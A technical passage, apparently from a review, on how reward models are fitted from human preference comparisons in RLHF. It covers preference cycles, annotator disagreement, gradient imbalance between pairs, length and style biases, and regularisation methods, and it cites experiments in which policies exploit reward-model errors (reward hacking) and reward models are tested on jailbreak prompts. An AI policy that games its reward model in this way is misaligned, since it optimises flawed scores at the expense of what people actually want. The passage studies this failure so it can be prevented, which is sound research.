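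Luo and colleagues tested the theory on simulated preferences with ten input features and two possible answers. The true reward was a sine function of a weighted sum of the features' sines. They trained networks 4 to 4,096 units wide and 3 to 13 layers deep, each 50 times, on 16,384 comparisons. Regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, which the trade-off between the two errors predicts. Many intermediate sizes did almost equally well, so a developer would not need to know β to choose one.

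In a second experiment, they took between 10% and 80% of the training pairs and redrew their preference probabilities at random between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret rose with the share of altered pairs and varied more between runs. This confirms that uninformative labels increase regret, but it is a weak test of the margin condition, because that condition concerns how often the true reward produces nearly even preferences, and the altered labels no longer depended on the true reward.

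### Coverage

An average error over the training pairs can hide large errors on answers that people rarely compared. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) has a bound that illustrates this for a finite set of candidate reward functions with values between 0 and 1. With high probability, the sum of the squared errors in the fitted reward gaps over all the training pairs stays below a limit that depends on the number of candidates but not on the number of pairs.

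Suppose that limit is 100 and there are a million pairs. The typical error is then at most 0.01. But the same total could also come from just 25 pairs with an error of 2, the largest possible when both gaps lie between −1 and 1. If those 25 pairs are the only ones that contain, say, legal advice, the reward model could be completely wrong about legal advice and still satisfy the bound. The bound implies nothing about kinds of answers that appear in no pair. If a policy mostly produced such answers, the reward model's errors on them would be far above the average.

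To handle this, Luo and colleagues explicitly assume that the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian matrix stays above a positive constant. The matrix records the share of comparisons made between each pair of answers, and the bound on the squared error is inversely proportional to the constant. With three answers, and comparisons split evenly between A–B and A–C, the eigenvalue is 0.5. If only one comparison in a thousand is A–C, as in Zhu and colleagues' example of the unlucky arm, the eigenvalue falls to 0.0015 and the bound becomes 333 times as large.

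A language model has no fixed set of answers, so coverage depends on how well the network generalizes from one answer to another. Qiu and colleagues prove that the fitted reward gaps converge to the true ones for all pairs of answers at once if the remaining uncertainty vanishes uniformly over all pairs. Most of the difficulty lies in meeting that condition. To improve generalization, they generate answers as branches of a tree, so that many answers share an opening. In their theoretical model, this reduces the uncertainty by a factor of up to order log n/log log n. On three language tasks, their method won an average of 65% of comparisons with baselines.

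### The limit when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

So far, some reward function was assumed to generate the labels. Without that assumption the fit usually still converges. If people prefer the first answer of a pair with probability p and the reward model predicts q, the expected loss is

−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q),

where the entropy H(p) does not depend on the reward. With unlimited data, the best fit is therefore the reward whose predictions are closest to people's choices in KL divergence, averaged over the pairs as the developers sampled them. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) notes the general version: under regularity conditions, maximum likelihood with a wrong model converges to the closest distribution the model can express.

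Suppose people's preferences form a cycle, in which they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If developers sample the three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are all equal by symmetry, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. The average loss stays 0.08 above the entropy however many labels they collect.

Now suppose that half the comparisons are between A and B, a quarter between B and C, and a quarter between A and C. People's preferences are unchanged and still give no overall ranking, but the uneven sampling makes the best fit rank A first, C second and B third, with A 0.32 above B and C 0.16 above B. The fit predicts that A beats C 54% of the time, although C actually wins 70%.

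*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when preferences are weak, the limit is approximately a least-squares fit of score gaps to the log-odds of people's choices, with each pair weighted by how often it was sampled. The fit discards the cyclic part of the log-odds, and what remains depends on which pairs developers sampled. In the example above, least squares gives gaps of 0.34 and 0.17, close to the exact values. The paper also constructs a three-item case in which the fitted reward ranks B above A although A is the best item.

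Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. If a third of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

### Annotators with hidden differences

Even without a cycle, pooling annotators can change the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that, with hidden context, the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, an unrestricted reward function and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

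The proof relies on the condition that, at the minimum of the loss, each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. When every pair is equally common, an answer with more predicted wins must have a higher score.

Their example has three answers. For 60% of people, A is worth 10, B is worth 3 and C is worth 2. Another 30% value A at 0, B at 3 and C at 2, and the last 10% value them at 0, 1 and 2. Given two answers, everyone chooses the one they value more.

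| Answer | Average value | Preferred to the others by | Borda count | Fitted reward (C = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 60% (B), 60% (C) | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 2.8 | 40% (A), 90% (C) | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| C | 2.0 | 40% (A), 10% (B) | 0.33 | 0 |

A has by far the highest average value and beats both B and C by a majority. The fitted reward still ranks B first because B beats C so often. Without C, the reward model would have ranked A above B. The order of two answers can therefore depend on how often each beats a third answer that loses to both.

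The rule also rewards strategic labelling, a known weakness of Borda count. If the 60% who like A best falsely reported preferring C to B, B's wins over C would fall from 90% to 30% and A would come first.

Hidden differences are not always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under a mild further condition, the fitted order matches the order of average values if people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across answers. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right because each annotator adds a personal bias to the true reward of each answer, and the biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. The problem in the table arises because people disagree much more about A than about B or C.

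Annotators judged half of the pairs in HH-RLHF for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but an ordinary reward model's input does not include which criterion they used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. They then fitted a distribution of rewards to each answer instead of a single number and ranked answers by a value near the bottom of that distribution. One version cut the rate to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

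No method can recover average values from comparisons alone in every case. Suppose everyone values A at 0, and half of people value B at 3 while the other half value it at −1. B's average is 1, higher than A's. If the two values were 1 and −3 instead, B's average would be −1. People would choose B half the time in both cases, so even unlimited comparisons would not be enough to distinguish them.

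A similar limit arises when people judge something other than the total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, study comparisons of short clips of behaviour, like those in Christiano and colleagues' system. The usual model assumes that people add up the reward within each clip. If they did, they would tend to prefer a clip of a car speeding undamaged towards a wall to one of a car escaping a crash with a scrape, because the first clip ends before the crash. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions, and this model better predicted the human preferences they collected.

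They also prove that, under the usual model, even unlimited comparisons may not determine which behaviour is best. For example, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but it can change whether a long episode is better than a short one. The two models are equivalent for complete answers to the same prompt.

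## Which comparisons dominate training, and which features does the model learn from them?

Pairs whose answers have very different internal representations in the network produce the largest training updates. A small but decisive difference, such as one wrong line in a program, produces only a weak update. Developers often stop after a single pass through the data, so a reward model may learn about length and format before it learns much about correctness. Several methods rebalance the comparisons and reduce the influence of style, but there is much less evidence that they prevent reward hacking.

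### Error times distance

The last layer of a reward model, the score head, computes r(x, y) = w·h(x, y), where the representation h(x, y) is the list of features that the rest of the network produces. If the two answers in a pair have representations h⁺ and h⁻, the reward gap is Δ = w·(h⁺ − h⁻), and its derivative with respect to w is h⁺ − h⁻. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss, −(1 − σ(Δ))∇Δ, therefore has the length

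‖∇L‖ = (1 − σ(Δ))·‖h⁺ − h⁻‖.

The factor 1 − σ(Δ) is the prediction error. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that the distance ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ also scales the update, even though that distance doesn't measure how wrong the prediction is.

Suppose the answers in a close pair are a distance of 1 apart and the answers in a far pair are 5 apart, in an unrelated direction. With w = 0, both gaps are 0 and both errors are 0.5, but the gradients have lengths 0.5 and 2.5. After one step of size 0.1 on the summed loss, the close pair's gap is 0.05 and the far pair's is 1.25. The far pair's gap grows 25 times as much because distance multiplies both the size of the update and the update's effect on the gap.

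Under gradient flow, the close pair takes 25 times as long as the far pair to reach the same gap. At t = 4, the far pair's gap is 4.57 and the close pair's is 1.31, so the model assigns 99% probability to the far pair's label and 79% to the close pair's. Much later, both gaps grow like log t and differ by a constant log 25, or about 3.2. The imbalance therefore matters most when training is short.

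For the layers below the score head, Xie and colleagues prove only an upper bound of the same form, assuming that answers with similar representations also respond similarly to changes in the network's parameters. The bound seems to be a fair guide in their measurements. In Gemma 2B, the correlation between this distance and the full gradient of the reward gap was 0.93. In Llama 3.2 3B, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later.

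### Weak updates for reasoning pairs

Xie and colleagues measured gradients on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs in four categories, Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient grew with the distance between the two answers. Reasoning pairs had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. In one reasoning pair, two programs for finding the largest prime factor of n differ by a single character. The correct program tests whether the factor j is prime, and the wrong one tests n. In a typical safety pair, by contrast, one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies.

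Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ/‖h⁺ − h⁻‖,

where μ is a running average of the distances in recent batches. In the two-pair example μ is 3, the weights are 3 and 0.6, and both gradients have length 1.5. The far pair's gap still grows five times as fast, because NormBT cancels only one of the two effects of distance.

They trained two base models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each, with these accuracies on RewardBench, in per cent:

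| Base model and data | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, ordinary loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.2 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 74.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

The paper reports an ordinary average of 75.2 in the second row, but the four category scores there average 74.7. With five random seeds and 40,000 pairs, Reasoning improved by 5.2 points (standard error 2.1), while the other categories barely changed. In the last row of the table, NormBT lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on Chat and 1.1 on Safety, plausibly because it gives distant pairs less weight.

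A small distance can also mean that two answers are near-duplicates and the label is mostly noise, and then a weak update is desirable. Xie and colleagues used curated data without tied ratings and warn that NormBT could amplify noise in other data. They also trained with stochastic gradient descent and momentum. Adam would cancel a scale factor common to all pairs but not the imbalance between pairs in the same batch, so the problem probably remains, though the gains from NormBT may differ.

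### How length can get ahead of correctness

Suppose the representation has one feature for correctness and one for length. In every pair, the preferred answer is 1 unit more correct. It is also 5 units longer in 60% of pairs and 5 units shorter in the other 40%. When both weights are zero, the average gradient of the log-likelihood is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the correctness weight and 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) × 5 = 0.5 for the length weight. The gradients are equal even though length predicts the label far less reliably.

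After one step of size 0.1, both weights are 0.05. When the better answer is shorter, its reward gap is 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.20, so the reward model misranks these pairs, which are 40% of the total. Correcting this takes about eight steps, but would take about 800 if the difference in correctness were 0.1 instead of 1. With unlimited training, the weights would approach the maximum-margin direction, which ignores length, so the bias in this example comes only from stopping early.

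NormBT would not help here, because all the pairs are equally far apart. It helps when some pairs have answers of equal length. If half the pairs did, the initial pull on correctness would be twice the pull on length under the ordinary loss and about six times under NormBT. Xie and colleagues did not measure how much length, format or tone contributes to the distances in real models, so applying their analysis to these biases is an inference.

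*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence in high-quality reward models. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open model, often favours answers with redundant spacing or made-up content.

The data also favour style, so training dynamics are only part of the explanation. In open preference datasets, people or AI judges chose the longer answer 56–63% of the time (figures cited in *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that, for log-linear policies trained with DPO, reliance on stylistic features such as length can persist even with unlimited data. This reliance can arise because the feature predicts the winner on average or because it correlates with real quality. Correlation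 with quality alone would not make the model rely on length if labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the model's features captured everything that annotators judged, since the best fit would then give length no weight. It can do so when the features measure quality imperfectly, because length then supplies some of the missing information.

Moya and colleagues address this by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in style, with a winner chosen at random. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, so they select the ties with the largest reward gaps. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a related method that rewrites the preferred answer without changing its meaning and gives less weight to pairs whose reward gap changes a lot as a result.

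The way a model computes its reward also affects which features it learns. When only the score head trains, a step on one pair changes the score of another answer in proportion to h·(h⁺ − h⁻), where h, h⁺ and h⁻ represent that other answer, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The rewards of answers with similar representations therefore rise or fall together. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the implicit rewards in DPO depend more on the exact words. Raising the reward of one answer can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. Across six language models, reward models with a score head were usually more accurate than implicit ones on paraphrased or translated answers. On mathematics and code, which were absent from the training data, the implicit reward models were as accurate or more so.

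### Reweighting pairs by their measured influence

NormBT infers a pair's importance from distance alone. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues instead estimate how each training pair affects a behaviour they want to change. They measure that behaviour with RM-Bench, which has 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect answer written in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed Markdown. The correct answer has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, the styles match on Normal, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate on Hard. A large difference between Easy and Hard accuracy therefore indicates a style bias.

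They first trained Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork dataset. They then sampled slightly altered versions of this reward model by continuing gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards the original parameters. For each version they recorded the loss φ on each RM-Bench split and the loss ℓⱼ on each training pair j. The estimated influence of pair j on φ is

χⱼ = −Cov(φ, ℓⱼ − L),

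where L is the average training loss. If versions that fit pair j unusually well also do well on the Hard split, the covariance is positive and χⱼ is negative, so giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The formula follows from treating the samples as draws from a probability distribution that favours parameters with low training loss. Giving pair j slightly more weight makes versions with a low ℓⱼ more probable, and the average of φ shifts in proportion to the covariance.

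Each pair's new weight is

ρⱼ = 1 + α·sⱼ,

where α sets the strength of the change. The numbers sⱼ are the smallest set of adjustments, measured by their sum of squares, that would produce a chosen shift in the losses if the effects were linear. Wang and colleagues chose a shift that raises the Easy loss, lowers the Hard loss by the same amount and lowers the Normal loss by half as much. They raise the Easy loss deliberately, because relying on style helps there.

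The resulting weights averaged 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.56, so the reweighting was substantial. About 5% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers and used the weight's absolute value. When the model scores the originally preferred answer higher by Δ, swapping produces a gradient e^Δ times as large as a negative weight would, or about 20 times as large at Δ = 3.

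After retraining on the reweighted data, the reward model scored 14.2 points higher on Hard and 14.0 points lower on Easy, averaged over five seeds. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The gain on Hard was 36 points for chat but only 0.3 for code. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

The new model's Easy accuracy also fell from 96% to 52% on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. The reweighting had reduced these pairs' average weight to 0.27. Restoring it to 1 shrank the drop from 44 points to 13 without reducing the gain on Hard. A target with a separate goal for each subject and split largely avoided the problem but lowered accuracy on RewardBench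 2 by 4.3 points.

These gains are easier to achieve than gains on an unseen test, because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the test. Wang and colleagues also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. Estimating the influences took about 2,000 GPU-hours, but developers can reuse the weights without recalculating them. The reused weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

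### Hidden-state norms

The distances between representations also change during training. The derivative of the loss is −(1 − σ(Δ))·w with respect to h⁺ and (1 − σ(Δ))·w with respect to h⁻, so each update tends to push the two representations apart along w. A larger distance then makes later updates larger for the same error.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that the length of w stayed near 1 while the distances grew and became more varied. They write the score as ‖w‖·‖h‖·cos ψ, where ψ is the angle between w and h. They argue that reward models generalise badly because the norms ‖h‖ spread out too much, so a few answers can get extreme scores because their representations are long.

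Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss. For a batch of B pairs, the printed formula is

λ·(sum of all 2B rewards / 2B)².

The paper's explanation doesn't match this formula. It gives a gradient proportional to each answer's own reward, which would pull back extreme scores, but that is the gradient of a penalty on the sum of squared rewards. The printed penalty has the same derivative with respect to every reward in the batch. This penalty is zero for rewards of 10 and −10, so it does not directly limit the gap between them.

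Hong and colleagues tested the method on 51,200 training pairs labelled by a gold reward model, ArmoRM. They measured how well the trained models' rankings agreed with ArmoRM's using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. For one reward model trained with the ordinary loss, τ was 0.71 on new prompts and 0.59 when the answers also came from unfamiliar language models. BSR gave the best agreement in every test. A loss that pushed the scores further apart did worse than the ordinary one, as their hypothesis predicts. Dividing out the size of the rewards completely also did worse, so the size seems to carry some useful information.

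### Less reliance on style, but little gain in correctness

All three methods have RM-Bench results. The base models and training data differ, so only the changes within each row are comparable:

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormBT | 84.6 → 83.8 | 59.5 → 60.7 | 29.5 → 32.5 | 57.9 → 59.0 |
| BSR, λ = 0.01 | 88.4 → 81.9 | 74.0 → 72.5 | 47.8 → 55.7 | 70.1 → 70.0 |
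| Patterning, simple target | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 66.9 → 66.4 |
| Patterning, detailed target | 87.6 → 82.0 | 70.6 → 71.2 | 42.4 → 52.6 | 66.9 → 68.6 |

Each method improved accuracy on Hard and reduced it on Easy, as one would expect if the models relied less on style. Accuracy on Normal, where style gives no help, changed by at most 1.5 points, so the methods did little to make the models better at recognising correct answers. NormBT's small gain on Hard also fits the argument that rebalancing pairs by distance only partly removes a length bias. The BSR row warrants some caution because other developers trained its baseline reward model. Among Hong and colleagues' own models, however, Hard accuracy rose steadily from 47.9% to 55.7% as λ increased from 0.0001 to 0.01.

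Better data can produce much higher scores. Wang and colleagues report 86.5% on Hard and 95.0% on Normal for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, part of a series trained on 26 million curated pairs.

### Effects on policies

A reward model that gives less credit for style should be harder to exploit by padding answers. Benchmark accuracy cannot establish this, because the policy may find overrated answers unlike those in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy. Xie and colleagues tested selection but not reinforcement learning. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled up to 402 answers, kept the one with the highest learned reward and scored it with a gold reward model. NormBT led to higher gold scores than the ordinary loss. However, the gold model had learned from the full Unified-Feedback dataset, which also supplied the tested reward models' training pairs. If both models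 learned the same bias from those labels, the gold score would not reveal it.

Only Hong and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning. The learned reward kept rising under both reward models. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score levelled off in the second half of training, which is reward hacking in the broad sense. With BSR, the gold score kept rising. This is direct evidence that a change to reward-model fitting can delay hacking, but it comes from one small policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. It also doesn't show that hidden-state norms were the cause, because a penalty on rewards can change the scale of the rewards and therefore the effective strength of the KL penalty.

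A second experiment used larger reward models and no gold model. GPT-4 judged the policies' answers, with a correction for length. The policy trained with BSR won 9.0% of comparisons, compared with 8.4% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, and its answers were 39% shorter. However, training with the ordinary reward model had not made answers longer, since their average length was 2,247 before reinforcement learning and 2,180 after it. The shorter answers therefore do not show that BSR prevented the policy from exploiting a length bias.

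## How do early stopping, soft labels and regularisation change the result?

Stopping early, softening the labels and penalising large rewards all keep the reward gaps finite. When people have compared an answer only once, some of these methods limit how far that label moves the answer's score, while others let it move the score as far as a thousand agreeing labels would. Researchers have measured the effect on reward hacking for only a few of these methods, mostly with small models.

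### One pass through the data

Most developers limit overfitting by training for a single epoch, or one pass through the data. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reported that a 6-billion-parameter reward model overfitted quickly when trained for more than one epoch, and its validation loss clearly worsened. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

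When OpenAI shuffled all its labellers' comparisons of answers together, the reward model overfitted within a single epoch. Labellers had ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers yield 36 comparisons, and each answer appears in eight of them, so one answer could contribute to eight separate updates. Putting all of a prompt's comparisons in the same batch prevented the overfitting.

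Many developers still follow the one-epoch rule. *RLBFF* (2025) trains its Bradley–Terry models for one epoch, but trains its generative reward models, which output their judgements as text, for three. In *Command A* (2025), Cohere reports a "catastrophic collapse in performance" during a second epoch and attributes it to memorisation. Cohere instead trains in two stages, first on about 4 million lower-quality pairs and then with smaller batches and a learning rate less than a tenth of the first stage's. Hong, Tang and Wang also stop after one epoch in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), even though they designed their loss to prevent overconfidence.

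The rule may be too strict. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained about 120 reward models, and eight of the best eighteen had gone through the data twice. The table gives benchmark scores, in per cent, for one base model with 8 billion parameters and one dataset of 270,000 pairs:

| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
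| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

A second epoch helped at the two lower learning rates and hurt at the highest, so the total amount of fitting seems to matter more than the number of passes.

A lower benchmark score did not lead to a much worse policy. At the highest learning rate, PPO raised the policy's average score on nine tasks from 54.1 to 60.7 with the one-epoch reward model and to 60.2 with the three-epoch one. However, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each policy's training, which would hide any later decline from reward hacking. When they instead used the reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, the extra epochs lowered the average from 51.5 to 48.0.

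### What a single gradient step does

Zhu and colleagues explain why stopping early can help by taking it to the extreme of one gradient step. Suppose each answer has its own free score and all the scores start equal. The reward model then gives both answers in every comparison a 50% chance, so each comparison pushes the winner up and the loser down by the same amount. After one step of size α on the average loss over n comparisons, the score of answer a is

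r(a) = α·(wins of a − losses of a)/(2n),

plus the common starting value. The published theorem omits the factor 1/(2n), which doesn't affect the order.

In the unlucky three-armed example, the number of wins minus losses is 461 for arm 1, −462 for arm 2 and 1 for arm 3, which won its only comparison. One gradient step therefore ranks arm 1 first, whereas the maximum likelihood estimate ranks arm 3 first.

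This ordering has its own bias, because it depends on how often people compared an answer as well as how often they preferred it. An answer that won 510 of 1,000 comparisons (20 more wins than losses) outranks one that won all 15 of its comparisons. An answer that lost its only comparison outranks one that won 490 of 1,000. A single step places rarely compared answers near the middle of the ranking rather than at the bottom, so a policy could still choose one of them if the frequently compared alternatives were poor.

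After one step, even the well-measured gaps are also too small. With α = 1, the gap between arms 1 and 2 is 0.46, while its true value is 1. Actual training runs much longer; InstructGPT's single epoch took about 500 steps.

### Iterative Data Smoothing

Zhu and colleagues designed Iterative Data Smoothing to fit the frequently compared pairs properly while still holding back the rare ones. It lets the reward model gradually rewrite its own training labels. Each pair has a soft label y, the target probability that the first answer wins, which starts at the annotator's choice of 1 or 0. The method alternates between two updates:

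1. The model update takes a gradient step of size α on the loss −y·log σ(Δ) − (1 − y)·log σ(−Δ). This moves the gap in proportion to y − σ(Δ), the difference between the label and the prediction.
2. The label update replaces y by (1 − γ)·y + γ·σ(Δ), which moves the label part of the way towards the new prediction. The paper calls this second step size β, a letter already in use here for the KL coefficient.

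Take a pair that people compared once, with the gap itself as the only parameter, α = 1 and γ = 0.5:

| Round | Gap after model update | Predicted chance that the winner wins | Label after label update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Here the label falls until it equals the prediction, at which point the gradient is zero and the reward gap stops growing. With a fixed label of 1, the gap would grow forever.

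Common and rare pairs are treated differently depending on the two step sizes. If k of the n comparisons involve a pair, its gap moves with an effective step of αk/n, but its labels always move with step γ. For a common pair, αk/n is much larger than γ, so the gap reaches the value that matches the observed win rate while the labels have barely changed. For a rare pair, αk/n is much smaller than γ, so the labels fall to the prediction of about 1/2 before the gap has moved far from zero.

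### Stopping in time

Zhu and colleagues analyse the method with two differential equations, one for the gap and one for the label. For any pair with mixed results, the equations have a single stationary point, where the gap is 0 and the label is 1/2. If training ran to the end, the reward model would lose everything it had learned from the comparisons. According to this analysis, the method works because developers stop training before that happens.

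The theorem applies when training stops at a time T for which γT is small, so the labels have hardly changed, and αkT is large enough for the reward gap to have settled. For example, if people prefer A to B 70% of the time, then with γT = 0.01 and αkT = 20 the predicted probability of preferring A is within 0.02 of 0.7.

However, these equations differ slightly from the published algorithm. They use one label y for all comparisons of a pair and apply 1 − y wherever the first answer lost. Suppose the prediction has reached 0.7 and y has fallen to 0.7. The seven wins in ten now have a target of 0.7 and the three losses a target of 0.3, so the average target is 0.58. The gap therefore shrinks and y falls with it until the gap is zero. In the published algorithm, each comparison has its own label, and all ten labels move towards the same prediction, so training can settle at any gap, as in the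 table above.

For free scores, or for rewards linear in fixed features, one can work out where the printed algorithm comes to rest. In the single-comparison example with small steps, the label falls by γ/α for every unit that the gap rises, so y = 1 − (γ/α)Δ. Training stops when y = σ(Δ), that is, when

1 − σ(Δ) = (γ/α)·Δ.

The same equation gives the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss with the penalty (γ/2α)Δ² added. With many pairs, the labels also drop out of the equations, and the method becomes gradient descent on the average loss plus γ/2α times the squared distance of the parameters from their starting values. This version does converge to an ordinary penalised estimate. The equivalence fails for a network whose features change during training.

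In the three-armed example, γ/α = 0.01 gives scores of 0.46, −0.52 and 0.06. Arm 1 ranks first, and its lead of 0.97 over arm 2 is close to the true gap. If γ/α is only 0.001, the labels adjust too slowly and arm 3 ranks ahead of arm 1, by 0.45 to 0.27. The method therefore protects against an unlucky label only if the ratio of the step sizes suits the data.

### A variant with the right limit

Zhu and colleagues also tried a variant that keeps the annotators' labels and multiplies each pair's loss by max(2c − 1, 0). The confidence c starts at 1 and moves towards the predicted probability, so pairs with predicted probabilities near 1/2 get little weight. The true reward gaps are a stationary point of this variant when data are unlimited and every pair has a positive chance of being compared.

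In preliminary experiments this variant overfitted and did worse than the original method. One likely reason is that, with a single comparison, once the model has started to fit the label, its prediction stays above 1/2, so the weight stays positive and the score gap grows without limit. Equal scores for all answers are also a stationary point, so the theorem doesn't show that training would find the true scores. Because of the poor results, Zhu and colleagues warned that behaviour with unlimited data may be a poor guide to performance when samples are few relative to the parameters.

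### How well Iterative Data Smoothing worked

The bandit experiments used 60 comparisons and either 10 or 20 arms, with an extreme imbalance like that of the three-armed example. Under maximum likelihood, the expected loss on new comparisons rose during training, and policies that moved far from the reference lost true reward. With Iterative Data Smoothing, the loss kept falling and the policy approached the best possible reward. Zhu and colleagues ran only one random seed because the results depended heavily on which comparisons they drew. The experiments therefore show that the method can help, but estimating how often it does would require many seeds.

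The experiments with neural networks are more informative. Zhu and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward to label pairs from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The test loss began to rise after one or two epochs under the ordinary loss, but with Iterative Data Smoothing it fell until it levelled off.

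Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.7, so the labels changed quickly. If the model gave the preferred answer a 60% chance after the first epoch, its label dropped from 1 to 0.72. If the model gave it only 20%, the label dropped to 0.44, and the training target for the next epoch slightly favoured the answer the annotator had rejected. A bad prediction could therefore make a correct label wrong, and they found that returning to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch helped.

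The policy test used PPO to train a policy with 125 million parameters on each method's reward model with the lowest validation loss. The true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model, but kept rising with Iterative Data Smoothing. Because the ordinary reward model was already the best early-stopped checkpoint, the comparison suggests that smoothing offers some protection beyond early stopping. A similar difference appeared on a dataset of summaries, although the two reward models had similar test losses there.

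Part of the effect may come from the scale of the rewards. Softer labels tend to produce smaller reward gaps, and both policies were trained with the same KL coefficient of 0.001, so the penalty was probably stronger relative to the smoothed reward. Comparing the policies at equal distances from the reference policy would separate the effect of scale from any improvement in how the reward model ranks answers.

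### Deducting for uncertainty

The pessimistic estimate, which marks down rarely compared answers, replaces the maximum likelihood score r(a) with

r(a) − λₐ/√n,

where λₐ is computed from the comparison graph and is larger for poorly connected answers. Unlike a single gradient step, this pushes rare answers towards the bottom of the ranking. The policy then avoids answers that look good only because of a few lucky labels, but it also avoids good answers that few people have judged.

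Zhu and colleagues cite a proof that a policy trained this way approaches the best true reward as data grow, provided that people compare the best answer often enough and the rewards stay bounded. When rewards were not bounded, the method failed to prevent reward hacking in their bandit experiment. For a neural network, the right deduction is also difficult to compute and takes a lot of computation. Partly for this reason, researchers often use disagreement within an ensemble of reward models instead.

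### Smoothing every label equally

Label smoothing changes every label in advance by the same amount, for instance from 1 to 0.9. If ε is the probability moved to the rejected answer, the loss for one pair is

−(1 − ε)·log σ(Δ) − ε·log σ(−Δ) = −log σ(Δ) + εΔ.

Label smoothing adds a penalty proportional to the reward gap Δ. The loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = 1 − ε, so with ε = 0.1 the gap stops at ln 9, about 2.20. Christiano and colleagues instead assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This limits the influence of labels to which the model assigns very low probability, but if people always prefer the same answer, the fitted gap still grows without limit.

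Smoothing keeps the scale of the reward finite but does not adjust for the amount of evidence. In the three-armed example with ε = 0.1, arm 3 still wrongly ranks first. Its lead over arm 1 is 2.20, based on one comparison, while arm 1's lead over arm 2, based on a thousand, shrinks from 1.00 to 0.78.

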